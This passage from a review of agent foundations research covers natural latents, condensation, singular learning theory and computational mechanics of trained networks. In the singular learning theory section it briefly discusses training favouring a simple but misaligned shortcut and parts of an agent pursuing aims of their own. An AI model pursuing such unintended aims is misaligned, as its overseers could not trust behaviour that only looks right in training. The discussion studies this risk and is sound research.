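Many pairs of variables have no natural latent. One example is the coin toss from the beginning of this report and the friend's account of it, which is wrong one time in ten and shares 0.53 bits with the toss. If Λ is the toss itself, mediation is perfect but the redundancy error is 0.47 bits, because the friend's account leaves that much uncertainty about the toss. If Λ is a constant, redundancy is perfect but the mediation error is 0.53 bits. An exact natural latent exists only if the two variables always satisfy some constraint f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) and are independent given the shared value. Here every combination of toss and account can occur, so there is no such constraint.

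Information theorists had measured what two variables have in common long before this. Peter Gács and János Körner's measure, from 1973, is the entropy of the most informative variable that we can calculate from either one alone. Aaron Wyner's, from 1975, is the least information that a third variable must carry about the pair to make them conditionally independent. For the toss and the report, Gács and Körner's measure is 0, the mutual information is 0.53 bits, and Wyner's measure is about 0.87 bits. The three numbers are equal if and only if the pair has an exact natural latent.

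*Applications of Common Entropy for Causal Inference* (2018) gives a more closely related method, which searches for a third variable Z that minimises I(X;Y|Z) + βH(Z). The first term is the mediation error, and the second penalises a complicated Z. In the experiments, simpler variables could explain less of the dependence between X and Y. The method has no redundancy condition, so it doesn't guarantee that another agent's model would contain Z.

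*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* gives a method for constructing latents. If some latent meets the conditions to within a given error, the constructed one also meets them, with an error larger by at most a bounded amount. Work on the mathematics of approximation continues. Aram Ebtekar restated the stability of natural latents in information-theoretic terms in October 2025, and a writer who posts as Haru published pieces in June and July 2026 on the classical measures, on Gaussian variables and on what is lost by approximating.

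### Condensation

In 2025, Sam Eisenstat published a related theory called condensation, which deals with a whole system of concepts rather than a single latent variable. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the theory with an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions, and a clerk fetches every notebook whose labels match any of them. The aim is to minimize the total amount of text the clerk has to fetch. If the notebooks on fluid mechanics and population dynamics both explained differential equations, a visitor with questions about both subjects would make the clerk fetch the same material twice. Putting that material in a separate notebook with both labels avoids the duplication.

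Eisenstat's theory favours organising information so that each question needs only a small part of it. An ordinary compression program, by contrast, packs everything into one file as tightly as possible, so answering any question means unpacking the whole file.

In the mathematical version, each latent has a scope, which is the set of observations it is about. For a question about a set A of observations, the score is the following:

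```
score(A) = Σ H(Y_B | latents of wider scope that include B),
           over every scope B that overlaps A

score(A) ≥ H(X_A)
```

Y_B is the latent with scope B, and X_A denotes the observations in A. The latents whose scopes include an observation must together determine it. A condensation is perfect if its score for every A equals H(X_A).

*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then one of two from that topic ("cat" or "dog" for animals, "hammer" or "saw" for tools). Specifying the topic takes one bit, and each word then takes one more. We could store each word whole, store the topic once for all three words, or store the topic once for words 2 and 3 and store word 1 whole.

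| Question about | Lowest possible score | Each word stored whole | Topic stored for all three | Topic stored for words 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 2 bits | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 bits | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 bits | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three words | 4 bits | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Eisenstat's main result is that two perfect condensations of the same observations must agree on concepts. If we collect all the latents whose scope includes a given group of observations, those from one condensation determine those from the other. In Kirchner's example, any other perfect condensation must therefore also contain the topic, perhaps in a different code, with all three words as its scope. A version with error terms covers slightly imperfect scores by allowing for information that has leaked into neighbouring scopes.

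*A Summary of Condensation* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) explains that a condensation is perfect only if we can calculate each latent from any single observation in its scope. The topic meets this condition because any one word reveals it, but a coin's bias does not if each observation is a single toss. The paper also illustrates the theory with 36 points on a plane, drawn from four clusters that form two groups and share a shape. A good condensation has separate latents for the centre of each cluster, the centre of each group and the common shape. A neural network that generated all the points from one block of random numbers would score badly on questions about a few of them.

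Gillen and Chiang also prove that a natural latent gives a condensation with at most twice the error, and that the agreement of two natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's result. But Eisenstat requires both agents to organise their concepts well, while Wentworth and Lorell require this only of Alice. A Bob who memorised the first batch of tosses would satisfy Wentworth and Lorell's conditions but have a poor condensation. Their weaker requirement is easier to meet for an AI system whose internal organisation nobody chose, though it yields only one concept at a time.

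The theory of condensation is still unfinished. It gives a way to recognise a good set of concepts but no way to find one. Demski, who admires it, warns that it is not a very good model of how minds work. *Relating Almost Perfect Condensation Conditions* (Benson, 2026) links the score to another set of conditions, which help explain when the agreement theorem gives useful bounds. It finds that a low score is the more demanding requirement. *Research Directions in Condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) lists these conditions among the central directions of current work, along with a version of the theory that applies to individual strings, as Solomonoff's does, rather than to probability distributions.

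### Objections

Besides summarising the theory, Chan, Lang and Jenner wrote out formal proofs of several of Wentworth's earlier results. One is the Telephone Theorem, which says that when information passes through a long series of noisy steps, the only information that survives in the limit is what every step preserves perfectly. The reviewers thought it worthwhile to find out whether learners converge, but doubted that this theory was a good way to do it. They also worried that the project had produced so little almost two years after its announcement.

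Wentworth accepted that several of his key claims lacked theoretical support. Based on intuitions from physics, he had assumed that the information that survives at a distance would be low-dimensional, but he now thinks this is probably not true in general. His change of view weakens the case for abstractability, since a large system could obey thousands of separate constraints and have no short summary. The 2025 theorems don't solve this problem, because they apply to a natural latent of any size.

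Harwood (2024), in *Abstractions are not Natural*, disputes convergence. He argues that when two systems share concepts, the reason is nearly always a similarity between the systems rather than a fact about the world. To share concepts, he says, they need similar senses, environments, goals, and constraints on memory and computation. He thinks that if the hypothesis applies only to systems alike in all these ways, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems have identical concepts.

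His best example is a game on a 6 × 6 board of black and white pixels, where the player moves a cursor and flips pixels. A program with plenty of memory can store a separate instruction for each of the 36 pixels, but a program that has to be short needs concepts that suit its goal. If the player scores for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half, the program needs "top half" and "bottom half". If the player scores for a white rim around a black 4 × 4 square, the program needs "rim" and "middle".

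A commenter on the post agrees that systems need similar environments to converge on the same concepts, but not that they need similar goals or constraints. If systems with fairly general abilities but different goals failed to converge, the commenter argues, that would be one of the clearest refutations of the hypothesis. On this view, natural concepts are the ones that allow correct reasoning with little computation, so a capable system will find them useful for almost any purpose. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, but they developed concepts of both once they could use them. A weaker system might have only some of the natural concepts, but it should not have an arbitrary set of its own.

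The game fits the theory of natural latents better than Harwood's argument suggests. The pixels start out random and independent, so the two halves of the board share no information, and neither "top half" nor "rim", the concepts that describe the players' goals, is a natural latent. But an observer who sees a finished board without knowing which of the two players made it can identify the player from either half. Once the observer knows the player, seeing one half doesn't help predict the other. The player's identity is therefore an exact natural latent, and an observer who wanted to predict one half from the other would have to keep track of it, whatever the observer's own goal.

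This only partly answers Harwood's objection. An observer with no interest in predicting the board would have no reason to form the concept, and Wentworth and Lorell offer only an informal argument that minds will tend to use natural latents. Harwood suggests trying to prove that an agent can't achieve its goals without a certain set of concepts. Alex Altair suggested to him that small changes in an agent's goals might lead to only small changes in its concepts. Proving either claim would better support the idea that agents converge on the same concepts than a theorem about translation would.

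### Tests

Some of the evidence concerns only abstractability. In a simulated network of randomly connected variables, for example, the information that one region carried about distant ones had only about 3 to 10 dimensions. This provides little evidence about human compatibility, because people have no concepts for parts of random networks.

Kirchner seems to have made the first attempt to calculate a condensation score for a trained network. The experiments used 50,000 short stretches of text at a time and recorded the model's activations at the last word of each. Kirchner broke the activations into features using a sparse autoencoder, which is trained to find many directions of which only a few are active on any input; principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation; and random directions, as a control. Kirchner then turned each feature into a yes-or-no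 variable, set its scope to the word positions it was correlated with, and measured how many bits the features saved compared with storing every word in full.

| Data | What the positions share | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial sequences of eight items | Seven hidden yes-or-no flags, each on 15% of the time | The autoencoder achieved 86% of the possible saving |
| Eight-word openings of children's stories | Stock phrases such as "once upon a time" | The autoencoder beat PCA, which beat random directions |
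| Six words, the last repeating the first | Which of 50 words was repeated | PCA beat the autoencoder |
| Random web text, templates with independent blanks, two-digit sums | Nothing that the model had found | No method was more than about 0.1 bits from storing the words whole |

The score did not simply favour the autoencoder. In the test with a repeated word, each autoencoder feature stood for one word, such as "gym" or "pen", and was active 2% of the time. Four such features carry about 0.56 of the 5.6 bits needed to identify one word in 50. PCA's features were each active for about a fifth of the words, so four of them could carry up to 2.9 bits. Kirchner reports that the methods ranked the same under every setting tried, but that the exact sizes of the savings are unreliable.

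These results suggest that the score measures something real about a network's features, but Kirchner points out that they don't test Eisenstat's agreement theorem. A test would require comparing the concepts of at least two good representations. Kirchner proposes doing this with two autoencoders trained from different random starting points.

Evidence about convergence between models is mostly indirect. Wentworth and Lorell cite the success of merging separately trained networks, and *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), in which Minyoung Huh and three colleagues argue that different networks are coming to represent the world in similar ways. Wentworth and Lorell also mention that children learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be very hard if they didn't already have most of the concepts.

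This evidence supports the slogan that minds converge, but it is weak evidence that they would converge regardless of design. Modern networks usually have similar architectures and training methods and learn from overlapping data, which are the similarities Harwood lists. A general resemblance between two networks also doesn't show that any particular variable inside them satisfies mediation and redundancy. To show that, researchers would have to take two models that make nearly the same predictions about two parts of the world, find a latent in each, measure the errors, and check whether one latent determines the other as closely as the theorem requires. They would also need a version of the theorem that allows for the remaining differences in the models' predictions.

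## Is singular learning theory a continuation of agent foundations?

Comparing the concepts inside two trained networks does not explain how training produced them. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed for more than two decades, bears on that question. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician then at the University of Melbourne, and the researchers at Timaeus apply it to neural networks. In *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*, Lin (2023) announced a two-week meeting in June 2023 and described the theory as a promising approach to AI alignment.

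### How many parameters a network really uses

In a neural network, many settings of the weights give exactly the same behaviour. Suppose a network multiplies its input x by a weight a and then by a weight b. It computes 6x whenever ab = 6, for example when a = 2 and b = 3 or when a = 1 and b = 6, so no amount of data can distinguish these settings. The network has two weights, but it behaves like a model with one because its output depends only on their product.

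In classical statistics, every parameter adds to a model's complexity, which is d/2 for a model with d parameters. The theory predicts that after n training examples, the model's loss on new data will be about d/(2n) above the best achievable. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right answer. For a network with 500,000 weights and 50,000 training images of handwritten digits, the predicted excess is 5. Giving every digit a probability of 1/10 has a loss of only 2.3, so the network should do worse than guessing. In practice, such networks recognise new digits well.

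Watanabe's theory replaces d/2 with the learning coefficient, λ, which depends on the shape of the loss around the trained weights. The theory's central formula gives the free energy of a region of weights. Regions with lower free energy are more probable under Bayesian updating.

```
free energy ≈ n × L(w*) + λ × log n

L(w*)  training loss at w*, the best weights in the region
n      number of training examples
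λ      learning coefficient: d/2 for an ordinary model, at most d/2 for a network
```

The coefficient describes how quickly the set of good weights shrinks as we demand a lower loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. Roughly, V(ε) is proportional to ε to the power λ. With a single weight w, the volume is just the width of an interval:

| Loss | Width for ε = 0.0001 | Width for ε = 0.00000001 | λ |
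|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 0.2 | 0.02 | 1/4 |

Making the tolerance 10,000 times stricter divides the width for w² by 100 and the width for w⁴ by only 10. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) describes λ as roughly the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error, which is half a bit for w² and a quarter of a bit for w⁴. A weight with no effect on the loss needs no bits. In the network above, moving off the curve ab = 6 raises the loss as w² does, and moving along it leaves the loss unchanged, so λ is 1/2, whereas the classical count gives 1.

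The formula also shows how training on good data could go wrong. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) considers a network that could settle on either a simple but misaligned solution or a complex but aligned one that fits the data better. As an invented example, let the simple solution have a loss of 0.11 and λ = 10, and the complex one a loss of 0.10 and λ = 50.

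| Training examples | Free energy of the shortcut | Free energy of the intended solution |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,192 | 1,461 |
| 100,000 | 11,115 | 10,576 |

A Bayesian learner would prefer the shortcut until it had seen about 43,000 examples, although the intended solution fits the data better from the start. But developers train networks by gradient descent, which gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, and nobody has proved that it behaves like Bayesian updating. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite one encouraging case, a 2025 study of small transformers trained on regression problems, by Liam Carroll and others. The networks first approached a general solution with a low coefficient, then moved to one with a higher coefficient that memorised the training problems.

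### Does the theory explain why networks generalise?

Although λ looks like a measure of simplicity, Joar Skalse argued in November 2023 that the theory does not explain why large networks do well on new data. He had attended a workshop on the theory that June. His counterexample in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) is a model with 15 parameters that learns polynomials. The constant term is one parameter, the coefficient of x is a product of two, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. The constant 1 is the simplest polynomial through the point (1, 1), but Skalse claimed that the theory favours x⁴, because more changes to the parameters leave that function the same.

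The example may not work as stated. Murfet was unsure which polynomial had the lower coefficient, and by the usual rules they tie, since each of the five terms adds 1/2 to λ whatever its value. But he agreed that somebody could build a model with the property Skalse wanted. One such model, with a single parameter w, is f(x) = (1 − w²)x². If the true function is x², the loss near w = 0 rises as w⁴ and λ is 1/4. If the true function is zero, the loss near w = 1 rises as (w − 1)² and λ is 1/2, so by this measure x² is simpler than zero.

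Skalse argues more generally that a Bayesian learner's guesses about new cases depend on its prior over parameters and on which function each parameter setting produces. Watanabe's theorems hold for almost any choice of either, so they can't explain what is special about neural networks. Skalse also thought that results about unlimited data did not address the puzzle, because classical theory already explains why learners succeed when data are plentiful. His own explanation is that in neural networks simple functions have exponentially more weight settings than complicated ones, and that gradient descent picks more or less at random among the settings that fit the data.

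Murfet replied that he thought the theory came close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all, but conceded that its results were "far from resolving" why neural networks in fact do so. The theory gives a formula for the expected loss on new data, L₀ + (λ + ν)/n, where L₀ is roughly the loss of the best solution and ν is a second measured quantity. The question then becomes why networks trained on natural data have low values of L₀, λ and ν. Skalse accepted that this reduction was relevant, and said that Murfet had described his criticism better than he had himself. Murfet also agreed that some popular accounts had misled readers. He now saw the theory's value in understanding sudden changes during training and the structures that emerge from them.

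Carroll, whose introduction to the theory was one of the posts Skalse criticised, called the polynomial example pathological and expected λ and ordinary simplicity to go together in practice. Skalse expected this too, but said it was an assumption about networks that the theory did not supply. *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* suggested that Skalse's explanation could count as part of singular learning theory, since it also concerns models in which many parameter settings give the same function.

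*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* adds the practical objection that the free energy formula is exact only in the limit of infinite data. For a network with very many weights, the error could be enormous at any realistic amount of data.

Later work has mostly avoided the dispute. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, still gives degeneracy, the existence of many equivalent weight settings, as a first answer to why networks generalise, but looks for the deeper answer in the algorithms they learn. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues write that the link between those algorithms and generalisation still needs to be clarified mathematically. Murfet's second question therefore remains open, and the experiments have concentrated on what changes inside a network as it trains.

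### Measuring the coefficient

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a realistic network, so Lau and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Starting from the trained weights w*, a program takes many small steps that combine gradient descent with random noise, while a spring-like penalty pulls the weights back towards w*. The result is called the local learning coefficient:

```
λ estimate = (n / log n) × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at w*)
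```

If many nearby settings are equally good, the weights can move around without raising the loss, and the estimate is low. For a single weight and no spring, the average excess loss of the sampled weights, multiplied by n/log n, is exactly 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴, the values in the earlier table.

Lau and colleagues checked the method on deep linear networks, which are simple enough that mathematicians have worked out the true coefficients, and found it accurate up to 100 million parameters. They also trained an image classifier, ResNet18, with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum. The settings that gave a lower coefficient also gave higher accuracy on new images. This supports the correlation that Carroll and Skalse both expected, but only in one kind of network, and it doesn't explain why the correlation exists. The true coefficients for ResNet18 are unknown, so only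 comparisons between similar models are very informative.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, followed the coefficient through the training of a language model with about 3 million parameters. They divided training into stages wherever the estimate levelled off, then looked for changes in the model:

| Training steps | What they found |
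|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learns which word tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | It learns common longer phrases and begins to use word position |
| 6,500–8,500 | It forms components that look back at the previous word |
| 8,500–17,000 | It completes an induction circuit, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever came next there |
| After 17,000 | No significant change |

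The researchers found similar stages when they repeated the training from different random starting points, and comparable ones in a 50,000-parameter model trained on regression. Since they drew the boundaries without looking at the model's abilities, the match is unlikely to be an accident. But the match is only in timing, and they say they have not shown that changes in degeneracy cause changes in ability. The coefficient also fell in some stages, including the one from step 6,500 to 8,500, whereas it rises in the transitions from Watanabe's theory that they used as a guide. They say that fully explaining the falls is an open problem.

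The next group of experiments estimates a component's susceptibility to a word in its context, which is how the component would change if that word were slightly more common in the training data. Researchers compute it from the same kind of sampling, by checking whether the component's effect on the overall loss and the model's loss on that word vary together. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used susceptibilities to identify the induction circuit in a 3-million-parameter model, and *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) tracked the circuit's growth during training.

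In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) computed susceptibilities for 780,000 words in context in Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. They found 510 interpretable clusters of words, such as words that start sentences or left brackets in mathematical functions. Half of the clusters matched features that sparse autoencoders had found in Pythia-70M, a model about five times the size. Because the two methods are quite different, their agreement is good evidence that those clusters reflect something in the models, but the other half lack that evidence. The clusters also persisted in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

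Data attribution asks which training examples are responsible for a given prediction. The standard method inverts a matrix of the loss's curvature, which has no inverse when the loss is flat in some directions. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead samples nearby weights and records which losses rise and fall together. In Pythia-2.8B, the losses on "She" and the French "elle" moved together, as did those on "3" and "three". The paper reports that the method predicts the effect of retraining on altered data at least as well as the best standard approximations. But it gives no rigorous way to choose the amount of noise or the strength of the spring that keeps the samples near the trained weights, and both help define the quantity being measured. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) repeats the measurement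 at checkpoints during training.

The most severe test so far is *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), by Ji, Wang and Sun of the University of California, Los Angeles. They studied how Pythia-1B learns to close nested brackets. They first switched components off and altered their outputs to find which ones the task depended on, then measured the geometry around each of the model's 144 components at 154 points in training. Changes in a component's curvature correlated with changes in its importance for the task (median correlation 0.51), but much of this came from a trend shared by the whole model. Curvature is also a familiar measure that doesn't depend on singular learning theory.

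Their finding about the sampler is more damaging. With the usual settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. A spring strong enough to prevent this outweighed the information from the data. Estimates at this scale may therefore describe weights quite unlike the ones training found. The same problem may affect susceptibilities and data attribution in large models, since both rely on similar sampling. Other teams have already applied these methods to models with 6.9 billion and 9 billion parameters.

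### What it inherits from the original programme

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, including Murfet and Timaeus's Jesse Hoogland, argue that anyone who aligns AI systems by shaping their data needs "a deep understanding of how data shapes structure and how structure determines generalisation". Hoogland supports this by pointing out that today's alignment techniques are ordinary training methods applied to different data, and he sees alignment as a matter of choosing the right data. Passing tests is not enough, because two models that behave identically in training can behave differently in use.

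He compares the situation with steam power. In 1817 a boiler explosion at Norwich killed ten people, and a parliamentary committee recommended safety valves and pressure tests. Engineers got a theory of heat only decades later. Soares and Fallenstein argued much the same in 2014, saying that testing was insufficient and that the makers of a powerful system should be able to explain why it would work. The two fields also share people. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, one of Pepin Lehalleur's co-authors, helped announce the 2026 agent foundations conference.

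The problems are mostly different. The 2014 agenda was about what a reliable agent should do, whereas singular learning theory is about what training will produce. They overlap most on value specification, because the shortcut example shows how a network could fail to learn values that its training data specify perfectly. The 2018 survey also raised the problem of subsystem alignment, in which part of an agent pursues an aim of its own. Singular learning theory is relevant to this problem if that aim is a simple solution that training favours.

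Singular learning theory does not deal with reflection, logical uncertainty or counterfactuals. Its learner doesn't reason about itself, build successors or decide whether to trust them, so Löb's theorem plays no role.

Singular learning theory is in one respect further from MIRI's concerns about embeddedness than AIXI is. AIXI's actions at least affect what it observes next, but the free energy formula assumes that the training examples come independently from a fixed source, whatever the model does. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues list reinforcement learning, where a model's actions change its own data, as a further challenge. The theory does avoid one obstacle in the 2018 survey, since Lau and colleagues do not assume that the network can represent the true source of the data exactly and need only a weaker technical condition.

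Singular learning theory doesn't represent goals. In the shortcut example, the formula contains two losses and two coefficients, but nothing that marks either solution as aligned. A researcher who didn't already know which solution was aligned would have to examine the network's internal structure. Susceptibilities might help, because they connect components to patterns in the data, but the patterns found so far are things like brackets and sentence openings. Nobody has yet used susceptibilities to identify a network's goals.

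## Does computational mechanics carry the programme into trained networks?

Susceptibilities are used to find the patterns in the data that affect a given component of a network, whereas computational mechanics starts from the process that produces the data and predicts what a network trained on it has to keep track of. The physicist James Crutchfield and his colleagues developed the theory from the late 1980s to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems.

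Computational mechanics treats two pasts as the same if every possible future is as likely after one as after the other, since telling them apart doesn't improve prediction. Crutchfield calls the resulting classes causal states, and they are the states of the smallest optimal predictor.

### A dealer with two coins

Suppose a dealer has a fair coin and a coin with heads on both sides. He tosses one of them, and after each toss he swaps it for the other with probability 0.2. An observer sees only the results. The coin in play is the hidden state of the process, and the observer's belief state is the probability she gives to each coin. These are the chances of each result and of each coin being next:

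| Coin tossed | Heads, then fair | Heads, then two-headed | Tails, then fair | Tails, then two-headed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Two-headed | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

After each symbol x, she updates her belief η as follows:

```
new belief = η T(x) / (sum of the entries of η T(x))

η     current belief, a row of probabilities, one for each hidden state
T(x)  the part of the table for symbol x: entry (i, j) is the probability that
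      the process, in state i, produces x and moves to state j
```

She starts with 0.5 for each coin, and the first toss lands heads. The new entry for the fair coin is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.30, and for the two-headed coin it is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.45. These rescale to 0.4 and 0.6. Four more tosses give:

| Result | Belief that the next coin is fair | Chance of heads next |
|---|---|---|
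| (start) | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Heads | 0.4 | 0.80 |
| Heads | 0.35 | 0.825 |
| Tails | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| Heads | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| Heads | 0.457 | 0.77 |

A tail always sets the belief to 0.8, because only the fair coin can land tails and the dealer then keeps it four times in five. Each head after that lowers it towards about 0.31. After the first tail, only the number of heads since the last tail matters for prediction, and each number is a separate causal state. An optimal predictor therefore needs infinitely many states, although two hidden states are enough to generate the sequence.

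A causal state mediates between past and future, as a natural latent must, but an observer can generally calculate it only from the past.

### A fractal in the activations

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a transformer trained only to predict the next symbol represents these beliefs. The paper's main process, Mess3, has three hidden states and produces the symbols A, B and C. At each step the hidden state stays the same with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. The process then produces the symbol that matches its new state with probability 0.85 and each other symbol with probability 0.075.

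A belief about three states can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. An observer who starts with equal probabilities and sees the letter A has the belief (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If B follows, the belief becomes about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). Each of the three letters has its own rule for moving points in the triangle, and applying the rules repeatedly in every order produces a fractal. Simplex points out in its *Simplex progress report July 2025* (2025) that the fractal comes from updating beliefs and is not directly present in the letter sequences or the three-state process.

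The transformer had four layers and 64 activations at each position in its residual stream, the running set of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. The researchers fed it every possible input of up to ten letters, calculated the correct belief for each, and used linear regression to predict that belief from the activations. The predicted points reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, which is a typical error of around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

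A regression on 64 numbers can find a pattern that isn't there, so they ran several controls. The fractal emerged gradually during training, as the network's predictions improved. It also appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which input belonged to which point of the fractal, the regression mapped every input to the middle of the triangle.

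These controls leave another explanation open. In Mess3, the probabilities for the next letter are a linear function of the beliefs. The chance of A, for example, is 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in the first state. Any network that linearly represented accurate next-letter probabilities would therefore show the same fractal. A second process gives a better test. It repeatedly produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. An observer who knows her place in the cycle has to remember the first bit to predict the third, although it doesn't help her predict the second. Distances between the network's activations matched distances between beliefs closely (R² of 0.95) and distances between next-bit predictions poorly (0.31). The beliefs could be read from all the layers together but not from any single layer.

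The theory alone does not imply the result. Optimal prediction requires the network to keep the information, but not to store it linearly, and Shai and colleagues cite a transformer built by hand to predict the second process without a linear representation of beliefs. They had also not tested whether the network uses the beliefs it represents.

### How a transformer updates, and what it updates

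The formula above multiplies by one table after another, so each step needs the result of the previous one. An attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions, adds up contributions from earlier positions all at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* that attention heads carry out a partial, parallel version of Bayesian updating. By adjusting the equations for this constraint, they predicted the attention pattern and the shapes in the activations in detail.

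For some processes, the word "belief" fits what a network stores less well. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, studied sequences that a short list of numbers can track perfectly, though no finite classical model can. The numbers follow the same kind of update, but they are not probabilities of hidden states. Transformers and two types of recurrent network all learned such representations from ordinary next-symbol training. This supports the theory's account of what a predictor has to store, but it makes the stored contents harder to interpret, because there is no finite list of hidden states that they could be beliefs about.

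### Separate beliefs about separate parts

If two dealers work independently, a joint belief about both coins needs three numbers, because there are four combinations and their probabilities sum to one. Two separate beliefs hold the same information in two numbers. The difference grows quickly with the number of parts. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent processes, each with a three-dimensional hidden state, into a single stream of 432 symbols. A joint representation needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions and a factored one needs 5 × 2 = 10. In the trained network, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations. Most of the networks had only 120 dimensions, too few for the joint form, but networks with 480 gave similar results, so a shortage of dimensions doesn't explain the factored form.

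The researchers then replaced some of the symbols at random. Because an observer can't tell which symbols are noise, her beliefs about the five parts become correlated, and tracking each part separately loses information. The networks still settled on about ten dimensions early in training. With 20% noise they stayed near that number, and with more noise they later expanded. The researchers interpret this as a built-in bias toward dividing the world into parts, even when doing so makes predictions less accurate. As in Mess3, each part's belief corresponds exactly to its next-symbol probabilities, so the experiment is evidence about how networks arrange predictive information, but not about whether they represent more than they need to predict the next symbol.

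### Large pretrained models

Nobody has yet shown that a large language model trained on ordinary text tracks belief states in this sense. One obstacle is that nobody knows the hidden states behind such text, so researchers can't work out the correct beliefs to compare with the activations.

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched one layer of the language model Gemma-2-9B, with support from Simplex. He grouped the features found by a sparse autoencoder, looked for groups whose activity filled out a triangle or a tetrahedron, and selected 13. A group could look like a triangle merely because each feature covers a different kind of text, so he checked whether a point's position in the shape predicted the next word better than any single feature did. Five groups passed on at least one of two sets of samples.

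Levinson reports that none of three control groups, made from randomly chosen features, passed. A note to his results contradicts this, but the figures support his report. Three controls are also very few, since all three would fail about 23% of the time even if random groups passed as often as the selected ones. In the most promising group, the corners seemed to stand for first-, second- and third-person text. Pushing the activations towards a corner changed the model's writing as expected, with a score of 0.42 against 0.36 for the best control. He calls the results preliminary and does not claim to have proved that the model tracks beliefs.

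*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) also studies the geometry of beliefs in large language models, but it uses "beliefs" to mean the probabilities a model assigns to answers and claims given a prompt.

### A foundation for understanding minds

Adam Shai and Paul Riechers, the founders of Simplex, want to do more than explain toy networks. In a funding request, Simplex describes its aim as a "principled science of AI cognitive capabilities", which would connect the structure of training data to a model's internals and behaviour. In a conversation with Mahalingam (2025) in *Understanding intelligence*, they also discussed what the work could reveal about intelligence in general.

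The case for this rests on the theory's generality. A hidden-state process can describe any source of sequences if it can have infinitely many states. Any system that predicts the source as well as possible, whether a transformer or a brain, has to distinguish the same pasts. But because this kind of description fits every source, it doesn't rule anything out. The theory makes precise predictions about Mess3 because the researchers chose the process and knew its three states.

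It also covers only part of the 2018 survey's problem of embedded world-models. An optimal predictor may be arbitrarily large, while a real network has to compress. Shai and colleagues conceded in 2024 that beliefs about a board game or natural language would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, and left open how a network would compress them. In a first measurement of this, the 2026 experiments found that networks tend to drop the correlations between parts first. But the network in these experiments, like AIXI, is never part of the process it predicts, so it doesn't have to model itself.

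According to *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026), the theory also makes no prediction about sequences held out of training. It determines which pasts an optimal predictor must distinguish, but not what a trained network will do with a past unlike any in its training data. This matters for safety because unfamiliar situations are the main worry there.

### Agents that act

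The observer in the coin example only watches. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, extend the theory to agents whose actions affect what happens next. They write from the point of view of somebody who wants to test an AI agent in a simulated world before releasing it. A simulation for a simple robot need not include the quantum physics of the whole planet, only whatever could make a difference to what the robot observes. Two histories now count as the same if every sequence of future actions would lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities. Kosoy had described the same classes in 2019 under the name "instrumental states". The belief update gains an action a and an outcome y:

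```
new belief in s′ = Σ[s]  p(y, s′ | a, s) × (old belief in s),  rescaled to add up to 1
```

Rosas and his colleagues proved that the machine built from these classes is the smallest world model that uses only information from the past. Designers can sometimes make a model smaller by allowing negative "probabilities", but then they can no longer run it step by step or say what its states mean. They can run another kind of model backwards from a bad outcome to find what led to it, though not every world model is reversible.

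This theory describes what an agent could learn about its world, but not what it should do. Suppose the observer may ask the dealer to pick the next coin at random instead of by his usual rule. After a tail, asking raises the chance of the two-headed coin from 0.2 to 0.5. An observer who wins money on heads should ask, and one with the same beliefs who wins money on tails should not. A researcher who found those beliefs in a network's activations would still not know which of the two players the network was. The update also treats the action as an outside input, so it does not address the five-and-ten problem, in which the agent has to reason about an action that its own program may never take.

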